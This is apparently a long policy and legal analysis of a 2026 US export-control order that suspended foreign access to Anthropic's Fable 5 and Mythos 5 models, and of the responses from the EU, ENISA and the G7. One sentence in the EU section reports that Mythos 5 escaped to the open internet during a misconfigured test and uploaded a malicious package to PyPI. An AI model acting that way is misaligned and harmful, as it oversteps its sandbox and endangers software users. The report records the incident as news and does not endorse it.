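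In the letter, however, Lutnick named the models themselves, not just their weights. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

A model's answer could be a controlled export whether or not the user received the model itself. ECRA defines "technology" to include information "necessary" to develop, produce or use another item, while the EAR use the word "required". If Fable 5 gave someone in Brazil the information needed to build a hacking tool that the EAR control, that answer could be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have sent it abroad.

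But it does not fit the letter well. Lutnick did not refer to particular answers or identify the controlled items they might help someone make. Most answers have nothing to do with such items. Someone in Brazil who asks for help with a spreadsheet gets no controlled technology, so Commerce would have to justify blocking that person as a precaution. Rozenshtein argues that this justification depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough to stop the dangerous answers, a point on which the company and the government disagreed.

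One reading is that any foreign use of the model counts as an export. This fits the order best, since Anthropic understood the order as a ban on all foreign access. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Loveless sets out the case for the government. Export controls have long covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is a dual-use capability. If officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners access to the model's hacking capabilities, they could reasonably stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

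That explains why officials might want such a power, but it doesn't show which law gives it to them. Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former senior policy adviser at the Commerce Department, who wrote that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". He thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot or API access at all.

According to Semafor, Lutnick wrote in his second letter that certain trusted partners could now "access" Mythos 5, so he evidently believed that the first letter had restricted access, whether or not it legally could.

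### Whether an answer releases the model

For a foreigner inside the United States, the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule. Its argument would go like this:

1. Fable 5 is "technology" under the EAR.
2. Anthropic releases that technology to anyone it allows to use the model.
3. Releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States is an export to that person's country.
4. Anthropic therefore exports Fable 5 when it lets a foreign person use it, and BIS can require a license.

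Few dispute that releasing technology to a foreign person counts as an export. The EAR define deemed exports that way, and Harvard Law Review argues that Congress appears to have accepted the definition. The claims that using a hosted model involves "technology" and that it "releases" that technology are much weaker.

To classify Fable 5 as "technology", Commerce would have to say what item the model is needed to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word dates to at least 1996 and did not refer to AI models.

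Even if Fable 5 is technology, its users may not receive it. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that briefly looking at an item does not always release the technology behind it. Being able to access technology does not release it either, unless the person actually learns something about it. By the same logic, a visitor who glimpses a machine on a factory tour has not learned how to build it. A Fable 5 user sees even less, because the model stays on the server.

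The treatment of ordinary software also counts against the government. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then usually convert it into object code, which a computer runs but people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code. A company in Texas can therefore give a foreign employee a finished program in object code without making a deemed export. It would be odd if letting the same employee send questions to a program on a remote server were a deemed export, since the employee would receive less than the program itself.

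This comparison helps only with users in the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For a user in Paris, Anthropic would instead have to argue that only the answer, not the model, crosses the border.

BIS had previously taken much the same view of cloud services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote access to software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. Crowell & Moring (2026) report that for nearly 20 years, cloud companies had built their compliance systems around a similar understanding of rented computing power.

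Commerce could reply that a hosted model differs from the software BIS had in mind, because an accounting program does a fixed job, whereas a model can teach its user how to break into a network. But that difference concerns what the answers contain, so it is a better argument for controlling dangerous answers than for controlling all use. An agency can also change its interpretation of a rule, but Lutnick did not explain any such change in his letter.

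### Copying a model through its answers

Commerce's best response would probably be to cite the risk of distillation, which is training another model on Fable 5's answers. If a foreign company can reproduce much of Fable 5 this way, access to the model eventually gives the company something close to the technology. Anthropic would struggle to dismiss this argument, because it has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copied its models' capabilities through distillation.

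Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though the work is difficult and inefficient. BIS knows this and still excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, a model's answer should not count as a release just because it could be used for distillation.

The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be a more practical way to copy a capability than reverse engineering. But distillation takes far more questions than an ordinary user asks. The risk of it could justify limiting bulk use or banning accounts linked to rival developers, but does little to justify banning a Canadian lawyer who asks ten questions a day. Distillation also doesn't give anyone the original weights, since it produces a different model that imitates some of the first one's behavior.

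### Four users of the same model

Lutnick's letter covered exports "to any destination worldwide" as well as to any foreign person "wherever located", according to the passage reproduced by News Times (2026). The two phrases cover different people. Suppose four engineers use Fable 5 on a server in Virginia. None of them receives the weights, so a control on the weights alone would not affect them. The other two readings would have these results:

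| User | If any use is an export | If only dangerous answers are controlled |
|---|---|---|
| A French engineer in Paris | Anthropic needs a license for any use, as an export to France | It needs a license only to send those answers |
| The same engineer on a work visa in Texas | It needs a license for any use, as a deemed export to France | It needs a license only to send those answers |
| A permanent resident in Texas | No license | No license |
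| A US citizen in Paris | It needs a license for any use, as an export to France | It needs a license only to send those answers |

If using a hosted model is an export, the letter also covered Americans abroad, such as a US citizen in Paris, because an export is anything sent out of the country, whoever receives it. Fortune (2026) also described the letter as applying to "any user abroad". Anthropic, however, described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, which would not include Americans abroad.

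If the French engineer moves from Paris to Texas, the government needs a different argument, but the result is the same. In Paris, the model's answer at least leaves the United States. In Texas, as Tech Policy Press noted, nothing leaves the country, so the government has to show that technology was released to the engineer. This makes the Texas case the hardest of the four for the government to cover.

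The permanent resident did not need a license but lost access anyway, because Anthropic could not tell this user from the engineer on a visa. An employer could face the same problem. Suppose both engineers in Texas work for a company whose internal tool automatically sends code to Fable 5 for review. The engineer on a visa would then be using the model without opening Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that such indirect use could also be a deemed export.

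### Published software and free speech

The EAR do not cover published software, an exception described in Harvard Law Review as a "plausible out" for Anthropic. Anyone in most of the world could sign up for Fable 5, but Anthropic had not published the model the way Moonshot AI published Kimi K3. Users could ask Fable 5 questions but could not download or share it, and Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using it. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organizations, so the exception would fit it even less.

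Anthropic would have had a better argument that it neither published nor exported the model, because the model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

The First Amendment protects the exchange of information, and Congress has written some of that protection into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA's Berman Amendment prevents the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. On free-speech grounds, one can argue that a model's written answers belong in the same category.

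The Berman Amendment applies indirectly to part of the legal basis for the June order, although Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. Lutnick cited section 4817, which the secretary cannot use to control technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the amendment. If Fable 5 or its answers are informational materials, the government could not rely on section 4817, but it could still try to rely on the rule about military intelligence.

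However, the equivalent exception in the sanctions rules covers only materials that already exist, whereas a model writes each answer on request. The government could also argue that working exploit code is more like a tool than a book. That argument is reasonable for exploits, but it does not apply to other uses the order blocked, such as a user in Lisbon getting help with a poem.

### Other powers the government could have used

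Some laws apply to services, so the government could have used them without treating access to a hosted model as an export. But none of them clearly supports a ban on every foreign user.

The Treasury Department runs most US sanctions under IEEPA, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. The department could plausibly ban Anthropic from serving Russian customers. But the Berman Amendment applies directly to sanctions, and Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. Another possible basis is Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign threats to American communications technology. It was written for imports, and agencies using it have to identify particular foreign adversaries, which are unlikely to include France or Canada.

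BIS has a narrower power that seems to fit its stated concern better. Since 2021, its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* has restricted some activities of Americans that support foreign military intelligence. The restriction applies to support as well as exports. BIS might therefore have been able to stop Anthropic from knowingly helping the GRU without first deciding whether an answer is an export, but this power would not have covered a hospital in Lyon.

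BIS could also have added the models to its control list. The classification for model weights still existed on paper, but it did not cover hosted access. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category that BIS uses for items not yet permanently classified. BIS could publish technical criteria there, so every developer would know which models were covered. Listing a model would still not settle whether using it through a hosted service counts as an export.

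### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill on remote access when Lutnick sent his letter. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centers.

The bill would extend ECRA to remote access. Baker McKenzie explains that the government would first have to determine that using an item remotely could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The House version could cover a hosted model if the model counts as an item under export control law.

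The Senate version is narrower. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, it covers people, companies and governments from countries of concern, such as China, who use cloud infrastructure from outside the United States. Cloud infrastructure usually means rented computers and storage, not a finished product such as Claude. If the Senate version had been law in June, it would not have covered the French engineer in Paris or the one in Texas.

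Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power, since Congress would otherwise have had little reason to consider it. This argument is fair but not decisive, because lawmakers sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about an existing power. The Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, said only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). A court would also give more weight to the text of the 2018 law than to a bill that only one chamber had passed.

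The bill was still pending on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate does not appear to have voted on either version since. BIS's November 2026 chip rule addresses part of the same problem by requiring licenses for the chips in certain data centers.

### The questions from Congress

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked 12 questions, several of them about the law. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter. The members asked Lutnick to:

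- identify every legal authority he relied on
- explain whether Commerce had completed the process for identifying emerging technologies, and if not, what allowed it to skip that process
- give the factual basis for the risk of military-intelligence use
- say whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters, and whether any general control would go through public rulemaking.

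In their question about the process for emerging technologies, the members mistakenly cited a paragraph about the level of control. The question is still a good one, because section 4817 does require public comment, in subsection (a).

No written reply from Lutnick appears to be public. The closest thing to an official answer came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that the order did not need a review by other departments. That may be true under section 744.22, but section 4817 may still require officials to identify a technology before restricting it. Kessler did not concede that BIS had exceeded its authority, and said companies now knew that it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

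### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, filed the only known lawsuit against the order. The company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. It filed the suit in federal court in Washington on June 23 and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. Anthropic did not join the case.

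Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the order during the case. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

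The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) faces an obstacle because Congress exempted actions under ECRA from the APA's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Courts can still consider whether officials exceeded their legal powers, but such claims are usually harder to win. Because Legion's Canadian developers work in Canada, the court might have been able to decide the case without considering deemed exports. It would still have had to decide whether Anthropic exports a model when only the model's answers leave the country.

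No ruling or dismissal appears to be public. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court no longer had an order to suspend. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they sometimes make an exception if the government could easily repeat what it did, or if such disputes tend to end too quickly for a court to decide them. Legion could make both arguments, since the controls lasted only 18 days and the government could impose them again. In the Fox Business account of his announcement, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risks and did not say that the first letter had exceeded his authority.

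## How the European Union responded

On September 10, 2026, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Claude Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model five months earlier. The US order of June 12 explains only part of the delay. Anthropic had given no EU body access before the order, and more than two months passed between the end of the controls and the Commission's announcement.

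| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives no EU body access |
| May 29 | Commission officials meet Anthropic in San Francisco |
| May 30–31 | Anthropic offers ENISA a place in Project Glasswing |
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 18 | Date of ENISA's meeting with Anthropic, arranged before the order |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
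| August 2 | The Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| September 10 | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

### April and May without access

The EU had been asking for access to Mythos since April. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, Anthropic repeatedly answered that the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws and could be misused. But it had let UK AISI test the model. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to work with the British institute because it has no regulatory power. ENISA has no power over AI developers either, but the Commission, which negotiated on its behalf, was about to gain the power to fine them.

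In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

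Officials at the committee's hearing on May 6 sounded calmer. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the EU AI Office, confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access. Despina Spanou, another Commission official, argued that Mythos was only one of many such models and that the EU should not neglect basic security. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using less sophisticated models to fix their software.

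### The offer and the June meeting

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on May 29, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. That weekend, the company told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get Mythos.

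Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that, according to an ENISA official, the agency could not yet use the model. A source close to the talks said in the same article that the two sides still had to agree on a framework for "secure access". The Commission publicly welcomed only "potential future access" after several productive meetings.

Anthropic and ENISA arranged to meet on Thursday, June 18, six days after the US order. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reported that the two sides had set up the talks weeks earlier, so the meeting was not a response to the order. It also reported that the Commission had confirmed the meeting would go ahead.

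The order limited what Anthropic could promise, because the company now needed a US license to give ENISA Mythos 5. Commerce had apparently not restricted Mythos Preview, the older model, which Anthropic and the EU had been discussing in May. Nobody has said publicly whether the two sides considered going ahead with Mythos Preview, and the outcome of the June 18 meeting does not appear to be public.

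Reports conflict about when ENISA gained access to Mythos. On July 7, Bertuzzi wrote that it had gained restricted access through Project Glasswing. But in September the Commission presented the access as new, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted the three-month delay from the June release of Mythos 5. The most likely explanation is that ENISA had a place in the program by July but no working access to Mythos 5.

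Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the US government after June 30, which probably added to the delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also describes months of disagreement between Anthropic and the EU about the nature and scope of the access. It is unclear how much each contributed to the delay.

### What "secure access" meant

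Neither side has published the terms, but press reports answer some of the practical questions.

| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| Who may use the model? | ENISA. The Commission has not said how many staff have access or whether national agencies can use it through ENISA. |
| For what purpose? | Defensive work only |
| Which version? | Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. The safeguards on ENISA's copy are not public. |
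| Where and on what systems? | Not public. In June the two sides were negotiating how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend. |
| Who may see the findings? | Glasswing's general rules allow sharing. Any special terms for ENISA are not public. |

The question about systems was probably difficult because Mythos 5 is a hosted model. To check the software that runs an EU institution's email, for example, ENISA would have to send code to servers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls. The model's answer might describe an unpatched flaw, and an American company could then hold details of a weakness in a European government system.

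Anthropic had its own reasons for caution. Anyone who broke into ENISA's account could use the model to attack others. The model itself also posed a risk. On September 9 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. ENISA therefore has good reason to test the model on isolated systems.

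Anthropic allows Glasswing partners to share findings with security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. ENISA's access would be much less useful if it had to keep every finding secret, because it has to warn the people who can fix a flaw.

The European Commission is planning a more general arrangement. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on July 7, it asked ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, to build a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. Authorities and infrastructure operators could try models there on simulated networks. ENISA would control who takes part and combine the results. However, participants would have to pay their own costs and bring their own access keys, so the platform would not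 help a hospital that cannot get access to the model.

### OpenAI's faster offer

OpenAI approached the EU while Anthropic was still refusing access. On May 11 Politico reported that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, had written to the Commission to offer a model that could find and exploit software flaws. Osborne said the company had also begun contacting member states.

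Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and suggests that it could protect European institutions as effectively as Mythos. In UK AISI's advanced cyber tests, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos passed 68.6%. That small gap on one set of tests supports the idea that the models were similar, but Mythos Preview scored higher on Epoch AI's broader index.

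*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that ENISA had received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra by September. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and ENISA had it within about a week. The Next Web contrasts this with the five months ENISA waited for Mythos. The public record does not show when EU staff first used an OpenAI model.

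That comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI had been dealing with the EU since May, so it did not have to negotiate from the beginning when Astra came out. The five months are also counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, but ENISA received Mythos 5, which was three months old. Still, OpenAI had made its offer within about five weeks of the Mythos announcement, before any US order restricted what either company could share. OpenAI also stood to gain by presenting itself as the more cooperative supplier.

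### What ENISA has published

ENISA does not appear to have published test results for any of these models. Its main publication on the subject is *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026), a set of recommendations from July. Staff wrote the first draft on May 4 and made the last edits on June 18 and 19, long before the Commission confirmed access to Mythos 5.

In the paper, ENISA expected open-weight models to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. It also wrote that experts could get comparable results from existing models. If so, losing access to Mythos would put European defenders at a temporary disadvantage, though attackers would get the open models too.

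ENISA was more worried about what happens after someone finds a flaw. It recommended moving resources from finding flaws to deciding which ones matter and fixing them. One company told the agency that it had gone from about 80 publicly cataloged flaws in the first quarter of 2025 to almost 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day with frontier AI tools. ENISA warned that it and the national response teams might need more capacity to handle such an increase. Mythos 5 could therefore add to the agency's workload as well as help with it.

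The people ENISA consulted nevertheless asked for help for small and medium-sized companies, including access to the latest models. They also said European organizations needed to develop their own models.

### Restraint in the Commission, anger in Parliament

The Commission first responded to the US order on Sunday, June 14. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the risks of new models a shared challenge and said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners". He also said the Commission was studying the consequences for European users. In the statement, quoted in Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, Regnier did not call the order unlawful or ask Washington to withdraw it.

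At that point, Americans had lost the models too. Regnier's complaint became more apt on June 26, when only American organizations regained Mythos 5.

Virkkunen wrote on June 15 that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*. She had made almost the same argument about the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. This time she also called for quick adoption of the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

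Some members of Parliament were much harsher. In *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026), a press release from the liberal group Renew Europe, the French member Christophe Grudler said the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. He wanted billions of euros for European AI. His Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis said Europe would face "digital colonization" without its own models.

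Parliament's agenda for June 16 included a debate that Renew had requested on technological sovereignty and Europe's place in the AI race. The topic was broader than the order, but the group could cite the order as a new example. When Parliament discussed the Commission's action plan on July 7, the Finnish member Aura Salla argued that Europe depended less on American models than on the infrastructure behind them.

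The speakers probably differed in tone more because of their roles than because of what they wanted. The Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic and hoped to cooperate with Washington, while Grudler and Groothuis had no talks to protect. Virkkunen and the Renew members all concluded that Europe needed more technology of its own.

By July the Commission had warned in an action plan that Europe could remain dependent on systems "that others can suddenly switch off", as quoted in The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The plan had no legal force, and Virkkunen said no new legislation would accompany it. The Commission estimated that building frontier AI in Europe would cost hundreds of billions of euros, but the investment pledges it gave as examples were for €200 million and €100 million.

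The plan's most direct response to the June order is a "European Blueprint" for access to models with advanced cyber abilities, due by the end of 2026. The Commission and ENISA are to write criteria for which European organizations should get such models and how to keep them secure. The Blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. It could help Europeans prepare for another shutdown, but it would not prevent one, because it will be guidance that places no new obligations on developers.

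### What the AI Office can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Next Web traces the power to examine models to Article 55 of the act, but that article sets out developers' duties. The power itself is in Article 92, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page. It works as follows:

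1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. It consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. It can then evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models.
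4. It requests access, giving its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines for refusal.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access to a model can include its weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, and it can make the developer turn off logging so that the company cannot track what the evaluators do. These rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

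A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a model's risks or take it off the European market. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a violation.

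These powers serve a different purpose from ENISA's access. Article 92 lets the AI Office, or independent experts it appoints, check a model's risks and the developer's compliance. It does not entitle ENISA to use the model to look for flaws in, for example, a power company's software. In its action plan, the Commission similarly reserves the testing platform for defensive uses and leaves compliance evaluations to others.

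There is no public sign that the Commission used Article 92 to get Mythos 5. In May, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access, if needed, once the powers began. In September, he credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for the access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The powers may have strengthened the Commission's position, since the announcement came less than six weeks after they took effect, but the Commission has not said whether they did.

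Staffing could limit how often the Commission uses these powers. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, The Next Web reported. Some of its officials had told Politico in April that it lacked the staff and authority to deal with a major crisis. The Commission plans to support a separate European center for evaluating models, but not until 2027.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act during the dispute. The Commission had proposed the changes, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, so they were not a response to the US order. By coincidence, Parliament passed them on June 16, the day set for its debate on technological sovereignty, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

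The main stated aim of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was to simplify the AI Act, but it also expanded the AI Office's role. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. This would normally put both the Claude app and its underlying model under one European regulator, though there are exceptions. The National Law Review reports that the office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

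### Models that Europeans cannot get

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including an American company with no European office. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change this. An American company may be able to avoid the act by not offering a model in Europe.

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. For the models in this dispute, the likely results are:

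| Model | Can the AI Office demand access? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, sold in Europe | Yes |
| Mythos 5, supplied to selected European organizations | Probably, though Anthropic could argue that limited testing does not place it on the market |
| A model offered only in the United States | Probably not |
| A model still in development | Probably not |

Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which European customers can buy. The Commission could also argue that the two count as one model under the act, which could allow it to demand Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, even if no European organization had it. Anthropic could answer that the two are separate products with different risks. No court appears to have decided the question.

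The exclusion for development matters most for early warning. The Commission wants evaluators to assess the most capable models before they reach the European market. Bertuzzi reports that technology companies dispute whether the act's rules apply that early, and they have a reasonable argument because the definition excludes development.

Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic, have committed to using qualified outside evaluators and giving the AI Office any reports those evaluators produce. The Commission could therefore get evidence about a model without formally demanding access, though the evidence would come through the developer.

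### If US law forbids compliance

US and EU law could conflict if Commerce now reimposed a license requirement for every foreign person and the AI Office demanded access to Fable 5. Anthropic could face criminal penalties in the United States if it complied without a license, and a European fine if it refused. This conflict did not arise in June because the Commission's enforcement powers began a month after Commerce lifted the controls.

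The Commission's rules on access contain no exception for a developer whose own government forbids it to comply. Anthropic could apply for a US license, which BIS might well grant for a European regulator, and the Commission could set a deadline long enough for BIS to decide. If BIS refused, the Commission could still fine the company, but it would not be obliged to, and a developer that had tried and failed to get a license would have a strong case for leniency.

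The conflict would be more serious if the Commission wanted a thorough inspection. If its evaluators only sent questions to the hosted model, Anthropic could argue that it was not exporting the model. It could not make that argument about a copy of the weights sent to Brussels, or about source code shown to a European official in San Francisco. Even a license might not resolve the conflict, because BIS can attach conditions. A requirement that Anthropic record how the evaluators used the model could contradict a European order to turn off logging.

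The Commission's penalties would also be poorly suited to a US shutdown. Its strongest measure is to take a model off the European market, which the June order had already done. A fine would punish Anthropic for obeying Commerce, but only Commerce could lift the license requirement.

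## How other allies and the G7 responded

The G7 opened its summit in Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the US order of June 12. The host, Emmanuel Macron, asked the United States to share its best models, and diplomats discussed exempting "trusted partners" from the ban. The United Kingdom had already asked for an exemption. No ally is known to have received one before Commerce lifted the controls for everyone, and no international agreement on access appears to have followed.

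### The Evian summit

Talks on access began at the opening dinner on Monday, June 15, when representatives of several countries raised the subject with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order (The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). The next day, three diplomatic sources said the leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of trusted partners (Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)).

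Macron was the most outspoken. On Wednesday he said it was good that US officials recognized the dangers of frontier models but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, Newsday (2026) reported. He wanted allied governments' security agencies to work together directly, and he promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation failed.

His main argument was commercial. He said nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). This was a shrewd argument to make to the Trump administration, whose July 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to have allies build on American technology. Bertuzzi, in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, quotes the plan on this point and adds that the order came just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on supply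 chains for AI chips and critical minerals.

Other European leaders were milder. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government" and said the technology should be available to all countries, The National reported. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said European access to the best models was in both sides' interest. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly.

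Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and President Trump attended the leaders' lunch on Wednesday. Altman told the leaders to make the rules themselves and called for an international forum to set standards for testing models. Such a forum could tell governments how dangerous a model is without giving them the right to use it.

The lunch may have helped Anthropic more than it helped the allies. Trump had recently called the company "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post. After meeting the executives, he said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But his administration kept the controls in place for almost two more weeks.

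There is no public record of a firm American offer at Evian. Macron expected progress within weeks, but by June 22 the United States had not committed to any scheme (Chandler 2026, *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and was at the lunch, told the Associated Press that the consensus was "we need something".

The leaders' written commitments were mostly about studying AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes further commitments to share data, evaluate models impartially and develop common evaluation standards. The leaders also turned to the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which includes finance ministries, central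 banks and other financial authorities, to improve information sharing. These commitments could help a bank learn about a new kind of attack, but they would not give it access to Mythos 5.

### What a "trusted partner" would have been

Three groups have gone by this name. At Evian, diplomats used it for foreigners who might be exempted from the ban. It has also referred to the organizations that Lutnick cleared for Mythos 5 on June 26, all of which were American. OpenAI used it for the small group that first received GPT-5.6, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes.

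Nobody has published terms for the Evian scheme. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

If the United States had approved access for Britain as a country, Anthropic could have served British citizens but would still have needed a license to serve a Brazilian student in London, and it could not tell the two apart. A list of approved companies would avoid most of this problem if it also covered their foreign employees, as the June 26 list did. However, it would leave out the general public, and a small hospital would probably be less likely than a large bank to get on it.

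The stated purpose was cyber defense, especially against rivals such as China. That purpose suits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5, which people use for all kinds of work. A French translator who had lost Fable 5 would have gained nothing from a scheme limited to security teams.

Commerce would have had to approve the partners, and Anthropic would have had to agree to serve them. It is unclear whether a partner, such as a French bank, would also have needed approval from its own government.

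There is also no public plan for how partners could lose their access. The nearest precedent is the June 26 letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Under those terms, a trusted partner would have been nearly as exposed to a sudden shutdown as it was on June 12. A better agreement would at least require notice and reasons before withdrawing access.

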